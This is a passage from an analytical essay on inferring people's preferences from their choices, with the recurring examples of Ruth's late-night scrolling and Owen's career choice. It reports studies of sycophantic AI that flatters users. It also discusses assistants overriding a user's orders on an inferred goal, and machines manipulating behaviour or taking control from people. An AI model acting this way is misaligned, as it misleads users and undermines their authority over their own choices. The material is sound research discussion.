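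Specific requests such as "be concise" were more informative because they name something a model can measure, whereas "be helpful" could describe almost any answer a person likes. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

Profiles inferred from people's choices don't match what those people say they want very well either. Ryan and colleagues had a language model check whether each inferred profile strongly matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted. With the largest model, 56% of profiles matched the right person's description, but 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen person's, so many of the profiles must have been general enough to fit almost anyone.

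PRISM-X came closest to comparing a person's own description with a model trained on their ratings. For about half the participants, the written prompt included a profile based on their own description, past conversations and ratings. The model with this prompt received an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 65 for the model trained on their ratings. However, the models with written prompts gave shorter answers, which explained much of their disadvantage. The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues found that adding users' stated criteria to their past choices made predictions more accurate.

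None of these studies asked users to forecast their choice between two particular answers. Users who can already see both answers can simply choose, so they have nothing to forecast. A fairer test would ask users, before they see each answer, how long it should be and whether it should include examples, then check whether a model that knew only their past ratings could predict their choice better than these stated preferences could.

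## Predicting a choice and knowing what a person wants

A reward model trained on one user's ratings learns to predict which of two answers that user will pick. It may still not learn what the user wants, because people sometimes regret their choices. The case for letting an assistant act on its predictions assumes that predicting the choice is enough.

Suppose Ruth is trying to stop scrolling through social media late at night. Each evening a model predicts whether she will scroll, and it is right 95% of the time. This may take little skill, because if she scrolls on 19 nights out of 20, the model can reach 95% by always predicting that she will. It could still easily beat Ruth's own forecast, since she would be right only one night in 20 if she predicted every evening that she wouldn't scroll.

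At least four things could count as what Ruth wants:

- Her choice is what she does when she could do something else. She scrolls.
- Her stated preference is what she says she prefers. She says she would rather sleep.
- Her liking is how much she enjoys the feed while she is looking at it. She may enjoy the first ten minutes and get very little from the next fifty.
- Her reflective want is what she would endorse if she thought it over calmly and knew the relevant facts.

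The 95% applies only to her choice. What she says she wants can also differ from what she would want on reflection. Her friends' disapproval may lead her to say she wants to stop watching silly videos, but after thinking it over she may decide that an hour of them is a harmless end to a hard day.

### From a prediction to a want

To get from the prediction to a claim about what Ruth wants, someone could argue as follows:

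1. The model correctly predicts that Ruth will scroll.
2. She could go to sleep instead, so scrolling is her choice.
3. People choose the option they prefer.
4. The option people prefer is the one they want, and the one an assistant should help them get.

The model's prediction would then be a better guide to what Ruth wants than her own statement that she wants to stop. Even if the prediction is correct, scrolling may not always be a choice, because Ruth may move from one video to the next without deciding anything. Economists and philosophers have argued mostly about whether choices show what people prefer, and whether getting what they prefer is good for them.

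### The case for revealed preference

Economists who use revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson, infer people's preferences from their choices. In the theory's strongest form, a preference is only a pattern of choice. Supporters point out that people's choices can be observed, unlike a ranking in someone's head. Economists can also predict how much beer people will buy without a theory of why they drink it. And by relying on people's choices, they don't have to decide what is good for them.

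Announcing her resolution requires no sacrifice from Ruth, but almost every night she gives up an hour of sleep to scroll. A supporter of the theory could say that she values sleep but values the feed more. Stated preferences were also poor predictors in some of the research described earlier. For example, the traits that students said they wanted in a partner had almost no relationship to whom they were interested in.

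*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends a version of the theory in which preferring one option to another means only that a person does or would choose it from a given set. By this definition, Ruth prefers scrolling, and the model's record is good evidence that she does. But calling this a preference adds little to the prediction, and it gives an assistant no reason to help her scroll unless we also assume that people should get what they would choose.

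### Beliefs and commitments

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. One of his main objections is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, borrows an example from Francesco Guala in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly believes that it is closed. Anyone who inferred their preferences from where they eat would be wrong about Tony.

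Similarly, Ruth may scroll because she believes she would lie awake if she stopped. Her choice then shows that she prefers the feed to lying awake, not that she prefers it to sleep. If she is wrong and would fall asleep in five minutes, she is missing the option she likes best.

Thoma replies that we should describe the options as the person sees them. Tony did not see Pizza Vesuvio as an option, so his choice shows nothing about how much he likes it. Thoma accepts that this brings in some facts about the mind, but argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent would then have made different choices even though they did the same thing, so an observer could no longer tell from their behaviour what either had chosen. Whoever is right, a model that has only Ruth's phone records lacks information it needs about how likely she thinks she is to fall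 asleep.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices also reflect commitments. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). A passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) illustrates the last two. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, because other people's suffering affects your own welfare. If it does not make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, you act from commitment. Sen argued that commitment can lead people to make choices that leave them worse off.

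Suppose Ruth is on the feed at midnight because she promised to help moderate a support group. She would be happier asleep, but she thinks she ought to be there. Her phone records might look just like those of someone with a bad habit. An assistant would be wrong to conclude that she was enjoying herself, or to lock the feed to protect her sleep.

Sen complained that economists used a single ranking to stand for a person's interests, welfare, values and actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage in which he asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Hausman disagrees with Sen about how to use the word "preference". For Hausman, a preference ranks options by everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments, so the moderator does prefer to be on the feed. But Hausman also holds that people can prefer something without being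 better off with it, or even believing they would be. Someone can want a party to win the Senate while expecting its victory to make their own life worse.

Hausman adds that such a ranking can be careless or based on a whim. If Ruth knows she could sleep and scrolls anyway, he can say that she prefers scrolling at that moment, but this does not show what she would endorse on reflection. He also accepts that the economists' model explains little when the interesting question is how desires, intentions and self-control interact, as it is for Ruth.

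### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data on Ruth's behaviour would not solve the problem, even if the model could predict everything she would do in every situation.

They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair that produces it:

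p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose Ruth scrolls on ordinary nights but goes to sleep when she has an early flight the next morning. At least four explanations fit.

| Ruth's goal | How she decides | Ordinary night | Before an early flight |
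|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling scores 1 on ordinary nights and −1 before a flight, and sleep scores 0 | Picks the highest score | Scrolls | Sleeps |
| Scrolling scores −1 on ordinary nights and 1 before a flight, and sleep scores 0 | Picks the lowest score | Scrolls | Sleeps |
| Sleep always scores 1 and scrolling 0 | Picks the highest score if she has a flight to catch, otherwise follows habit | Scrolls | Sleeps |
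| Everything scores 0 | Follows a fixed rule: scroll unless there is a flight | Scrolls | Sleeps |

The first two rows describe exactly opposite goals but always give the same prediction. Someone who consistently does what they like least is hard to imagine, but the predictions alone give no reason to reject that description. The third row describes Ruth if she is trying to stop.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the goal and the planner. The fixed rule in the last row is simple by this measure because it needs little beyond a description of what Ruth does. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds a minus sign to the goal and another to the planner. The third row is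 the explanation most people would find sensible, but it scores worse on simplicity because it needs extra information about when habit takes over.

The argument has two weak points. It depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are complex. They support this informally, pointing out that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the result about opposite goals does not rely on the conjecture.

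An assistant cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if a person could have any goal, every course of action risks a large loss. For each course of action, there is at least one goal under which the loss is half the largest that any action could cause under any goal.

### Assumptions about how people decide

People often infer what others want, and often agree about it. Ruth's sister would probably see at once that Ruth wants to sleep and has a bad habit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot establish them. A machine could use them too, and the theorem does not imply that it would need many.

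Such assumptions can be based on how people reach their decisions. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and must decide whether to match Bob's bet or fold. If she wants to win his money, she looks at the cards, concludes that she will probably win and matches the bet. If she wants to charm him by letting him win, she notices how confident he seems, concludes that she will probably lose and matches the bet. Her action is the same even though her goals are opposite. Someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence could tell which goal she had, but would first have to know what the activity in her brain represented.

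The choice of assumption can decide the answer. Many methods assume that people usually choose what is best for them and make random errors, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/β), as in the model of obedience described in the first section. If Ruth scrolls on 19 nights out of 20, the formula implies:

Q(scrolling) − Q(sleep) = β × ln 19, or about 2.9β

Since β is positive, this method always estimates that scrolling is worth more to Ruth than sleep. Assuming she makes larger errors only increases the estimated difference.

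Other methods estimate people's goals together with a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the present. They could use Ruth's decision one afternoon to install an app that blocks the feed after 11 p.m. If we assume that people's plans reflect their goals better than their impulses do, installing the app is good evidence that she wants to sleep. If she later removes it at midnight, that is weaker evidence of what she wants.

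This assumption is controversial. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the true preferences behind them. This method assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with existing preferences, but people may form some preferences only when asked. The assumption seems safer for Ruth, who has said what she wants and acted on it, than for someone who has never thought about their scrolling.

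### A feed that keeps people longer than they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when a well-meaning platform takes people's use of something as evidence that they want it. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

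In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side is hooked and moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the feed's moreishness. The reflective side gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective side has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This gives:

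average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the reflective side is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the user there. The table shows what happens to Ruth if v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
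| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds both keep Ruth for ten items, but one is worth nothing to her and the other is worth twice as much as the original. A platform that recorded only session length could not tell them apart. It would see only rising use as it made the feed more moreish, until it passed the level in the fourth row. Ruth would then expect opening the feed to leave her worse off, and would suddenly quit.

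An assistant that Ruth installed to rearrange her feed would have the same problem if it too learned only from how long she stayed. In the model, however, use and value can rise together up to a point if the more moreish items are also more valuable.

The model is theoretical and does not show how often real feeds work this way. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. They further assume that the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who opens it every night must expect to gain overall. The model can therefore explain why Ruth stays too long, but not why she opens a feed that she would rather avoid altogether.

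### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, repost or linger. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

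Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and it left people feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. Selecting tweets by predicted engagement therefore matched what people wanted slightly better overall, but worse for politics.

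The researchers then ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by that person's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because people had rejected tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection. Someone who wants to hear from both sides might not endorse that feed on reflection, even though it follows their stated preferences.

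The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the algorithm had already selected half of the tweets available for the new ranking. Participants gave a quick judgment on each tweet, so the study compared engagement with stated preferences and did not measure what people would want after reflection.

### Flattering answers

Rating an AI's answer is more deliberate than lingering on a tweet, but ratings can also mislead. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. In two studies, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones, participants rated the quality of these answers 9% higher than other answers and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the same AI again for similar questions.

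In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to pick it as the one that understood them best, but no more likely to pick it than the other two as the one that gave the most useful advice.

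Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that people trusted an AI more and thought it more competent as its answers became more validating, but that both ratings fell when the validation went too far. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful, and that sycophantic help can mislead people solving problems.

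If Ruth asks an assistant whether her scrolling is a problem, she may highly rate an answer saying that she deserves to relax. A reward model could predict that rating perfectly, but whether the answer gives her what she wants depends on why she asked. After a bad day she may only want comfort, which is reasonable. If she was hoping for help with stopping, the high rating is misleading. Asking her to rate the answer again a week later might help show which she wanted.

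### When to act on an inferred want

An assistant has to act even when it is unsure what Ruth wants. The theorem of Milli and colleagues described earlier shows that inferring her goals can serve her better than obeying her, as long as the assistant's model of her is right.

Suppose, for example, that Ruth tells her assistant to lock the feed at 11 p.m. on 19 nights out of 20, and on the other night taps 1 a.m. by mistake. An obedient assistant leaves the feed open until 1 a.m., but one that has learned her goal treats the order as a slip and locks the feed at 11. In the theorem's model, as the machine learns more, it ends up obeying only the orders that are best for the person.

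The same reasoning goes wrong if Ruth's errors are not random. Suppose that on 19 nights out of 20 she gives in and orders the assistant to unlock the feed, and on the other she says "keep it locked". An assistant that assumes random errors concludes that she wants the feed, treats her one success as the slip and unlocks it. An obedient assistant would have kept the feed locked that night, as she wanted, and done no worse on the others. Milli and colleagues did not simulate this kind of mistake, but they acknowledge that people's errors are not purely random. They also show that a machine that picks the goal that best explains the orders takes the same actions even if it misjudges how large the errors are, but this doesn't help Ruth, whose assistant has misjudged what kind of errors she makes.

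A better model of Ruth's habits would let the assistant keep the feed locked when she asks for it at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument, since a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They add that a machine may gain by changing what people do. A feed could make Ruth more impulsive, then give her what she now reaches for and count that as a success. To detect this manipulation, the machine would need an account of what she wanted that was not based only on her new behaviour.

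To guard against a wrong model, Milli and colleagues suggest including more features of a person's possible goals than seem necessary, since a robot whose model leaves out relevant features can do worse than one that simply obeys. In their simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than purely obedient ones.

The other safeguard is a trial period, during which the robot obeys and checks how often it would have done what the person asked if it had acted on its own inference from a single order. If it would often have done something else, it is probably missing something the person cares about and should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots that lacked relevant features and did not worsen the results of the others. However, a trial would not detect the assistant's mistake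 about Ruth. Her order to unlock the feed makes sense for someone who likes scrolling, so the assistant's inference would match the order every time.

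## Constructed preferences: whether there is a fact to predict

Ruth's assistant misjudged what she already wanted. But people also have to answer questions they have never considered, and many psychologists think people form their preferences while answering them. If so, a model can correctly predict someone's answer even if that person had no preference beforehand.

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this idea in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They argued that people switch between several ways of deciding, partly to save effort. Someone comparing two flats may weigh up rent, size and location, but the same person comparing twenty may start by rejecting everything above a certain rent. The two methods can favour different flats, so the choice depends partly on how many flats they see.

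### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, created pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair consisted of:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

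In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

If both answers came from the same preference, students should have asked a higher price for the bet they had chosen. But when they had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students had rated their preference just as strong when they went on to reverse it as when they did not, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

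Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03).

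Random errors cannot explain the results. Suppose everyone has a true favourite in each pair, a share p of people favour the safe bet, and people sometimes make random mistakes in choosing and in pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet is both chosen and priced higher, and d the share in which the long shot is. Let b be the share in which people choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then:

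p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, when p is a half. The first experiment gave 0.085 for a, 0.425 for b, 0.031 for c and 0.459 for d, which makes the right side about 0.29. The other experiments also gave impossible values. A systematic error, such as a tendency to overprice long shots, could still produce the pattern.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript in which one student chose the safe bet all three times, yet his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and gain 150 points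 each time round.

The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to the 11 students and pressed them to resolve it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found similar reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972).

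A model could easily learn this pattern and predict both of a student's answers correctly, but those predictions would give no basis for determining which bet the student preferred.

### Prices and social security numbers

Irrelevant numbers can also affect what people say something is worth. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one of the products based on their answers.

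Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine. If their digits set the price at $25, it falls within that range, so they could accept or refuse, and they may say yes for almost any reason. Once they have said yes, they will price a better wine above $25. Their prices look orderly, as if they came from settled values, although the first answer was largely arbitrary.

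The effect also occurred when people knew exactly what they were pricing. In a second experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear more of it. They asked for an average of 60 cents if they had first considered a payment of 50 cents, and 40 cents if they had first considered 10.

Later studies of consumer products found weaker anchoring effects or none. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried both kinds of number and recruited students in class and by email, but neither difference explained why earlier results had conflicted.

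| Study | Students | Correlation between the number and the price offered |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | 0.12 to 0.41 |

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) describe the same trend in *Anchoring in Economics*, where strong and consistent early results were followed by weaker ones. Researchers disagree about some of the failed replications. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that one reported failure to replicate Ariely's work was entirely consistent with the original results.

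*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results on many kinds of judgment and finds a large effect overall, but also evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the numbers are random or people have money at stake. Both conditions applied to the business-student experiment, so its results may be unusually strong.

For the keyboard, the irrelevant number's correlation with price was 0.52 in the original study and 0.26 in Yoon's, so it explained about 27% of the variation in prices in the first and 7% in the second. The other 93% in Yoon's study need not reflect stable preferences, since it also includes noise and students' guesses about the keyboard's shop price. The stable rankings are also weak evidence of individual preferences, because when nearly everyone values the better wine more, a model can predict a person's ranking without any information about that person.

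### Defending a choice one did not make

People will sometimes explain a preference they never expressed. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

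Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who later said they had noticed. They were no better at spotting swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. The reasons they gave for choices they had not made were as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons they gave for their real choices, and some participants cited features that only the rejected face had.

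Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found it among shoppers choosing jam and tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 manipulations.

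More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap but say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained what they had done and showed all the pairs again, participants picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing them.

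Participants in this experiment were guessing which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so it did not test preferences directly. But a second experiment, in which 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces, also found that people kept quiet about swaps they had noticed. This silence may explain less of the 2005 result, because the 26% figure already includes swaps that people mentioned in an interview afterwards.

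People can have a preference and still fail to notice a swap. A distracted diner, for example, may eat the wrong soup without comment but like the other one more. The experiments are better evidence that people can invent convincing reasons after the fact than that they had no preference. A digital twin built from an interview could treat such reasons as settled values. Grassi and colleagues also cite reports that false outcomes changed people's later preferences, which would be more direct evidence that preferences are constructed.

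### What lies behind the answers

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes the traditional view in economics, that preferences exist before anyone asks about them. On this view, inconsistent answers come from noise or poor measurement. An economist who holds this view could say that the students really preferred the safe bet and that pricing was a bad way to find out.

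The psychologist Nick Chater takes the opposite position in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to consult, and that the brain improvises both their answers and their reasons. In his account, people are fairly consistent because they draw on memories of what they said and did. Chater compares the search for someone's deeper motives to asking what Anna Karenina really wanted, beyond what Tolstoy wrote.

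Hoeffler and Ariely report that most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences about things that are new to them. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction is often important but thinks much of the evidence for it has a narrower explanation. In his view, people find it hard to judge absolute values, such as what a keyboard is worth in dollars, so they rely on whatever comparison is available.

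Simonson also believes that people have inherent preferences, some of which lie dormant until people encounter the right object. For example, someone who has never tasted coriander may already be disposed to find it soapy. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, he also argues that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, by using methods that make construction especially likely to appear.

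*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear and that preferences can be stable even if people construct them. Someone who works out an answer the same way every time will keep giving the same answer. The reply also points out that context can affect how much people enjoy something, not only how much they expect to enjoy it.

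Stability over time is therefore not enough to decide between these views. The MovieLens members whose forecasts matched ratings they had given years earlier may have had lasting tastes in films or reasoned the same way both times.

Stability across different ways of asking is more informative, but people may remember their first answer and try to match it. A better test would randomly assign people to different first questions and ask everyone the same neutral question weeks later. A remaining difference between the groups' answers would suggest that the first question had created a lasting preference, while no difference would suggest that it had only temporarily obscured an existing one. Simon and colleagues (2008) noted that researchers had paid little attention to whether constructed preferences last.

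The evidence so far best fits the middle position. Preference reversals between gambles are too systematic to be random noise, while people's reports of habits such as smoking are very stable. This evidence does not rule out Chater's view, because he also expects people to be consistent about things they have often done.

### What a correct prediction could mean

Suppose Owen has lost his job and can train for free in one of two careers he knows almost nothing about. Air traffic control pays well, but most trainees fail. Land surveying pays less, but nearly everyone passes. If an adviser asks which course he would choose, he compares his chances of passing and says surveying. If she asks how much he would pay for a place on each course, he starts from the salaries and offers more for air traffic control.

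A model could correctly predict Owen's answer to either question, and each answer is a checkable fact. If Owen already has a preference, one of the answers misrepresents it, and predicting the preference requires knowing which way of asking is less biased. If Simonson is right, Owen may have an undiscovered dislike of night shifts that neither question brought out. If Chater is right, neither answer reveals a hidden preference, and the model has predicted only what Owen would say.

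The model could instead predict the spread of Owen's answers across many wordings of the question. Suppose he would pick surveying for seven out of ten wordings. If he has an existing preference and the errors do not mostly lean one way, the majority answer is a good estimate of it. On the middle view, the spread also helps show whether he has a settled preference, since ten out of ten would be much better evidence of one than seven. But the result depends on which wordings the researchers include. If they added five about price, and he picked air traffic control for all five, surveying's share would fall to seven out of 15 and the majority answer would change.

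A third possibility is to predict the view Owen would reach after reflection, perhaps after a month with people in each job. If he has an existing preference, or a dormant one, the month should help him discover it, but reflection may also change what he wants. Simon and colleagues describe theories in which people reach a confident decision by adjusting how much they value each option's features until one option is clearly ahead.

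After a good first week of surveying, Owen might start to care more about working outdoors and less about money. If he had started in a control tower, he might have come to value the salary and excitement. He could sincerely endorse either career, and a prediction that he would choose surveying would be right or wrong depending on which job he tried first. If he would reach the same view whichever job he tried first, there is a more definite preference to predict.

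### Dispositions as facts

Someone who believes there is always a fact to predict could reply that Owen's disposition to construct an answer is itself a fact. Before anyone speaks to him, it may already be true that he would choose surveying if the adviser asked one question and offer more for air traffic control if she asked the other. In the same way, a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Owen may have no idea that the wording would affect him, so a model could predict the effect when he could not.

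Given this reply, a model could still predict people's answers better than they can, even if they construct their preferences. But an assistant can't use the reply to decide which course to book for Owen, because he has both dispositions and each would lead him to choose a different course. To say that he wants one of them, the assistant needs a reason to trust one way of asking more than the other.

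An assistant sometimes has a good reason to exclude a question. Owen would presumably reject an answer that depended on his social security number, and once such questions are excluded, his remaining answers may all agree. It is harder to justify excluding either choosing or pricing, because both are ordinary ways of deciding what something is worth. Nine of the 11 students changed an answer when the experimenters confronted them, so many people may be able to resolve such a conflict. But they did so under pressure, and the other two stood by both answers. If Owen did the same, a model could predict everything he would say even though he had no single preference to predict.

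An assistant can also help create the preference it predicts. If it first tells Owen that he would probably prefer surveying, he may agree and then give later answers consistent with that preference, as the business students apparently did with the wine. The prediction would look correct even if he would have agreed just as readily with the opposite suggestion.

Asking Owen before showing him the prediction would reduce this risk. As another safeguard, Carlson and Bond (2006) propose showing people a list of possible features before the options. Someone buying a backpack might notice that they like nylon and dislike leather before comparing bags. Owen's list could include night shifts, outdoor work and a high risk of failing the course. If his answers still conflicted, the assistant could show him the conflict and let him decide how much the salary is worth to him.
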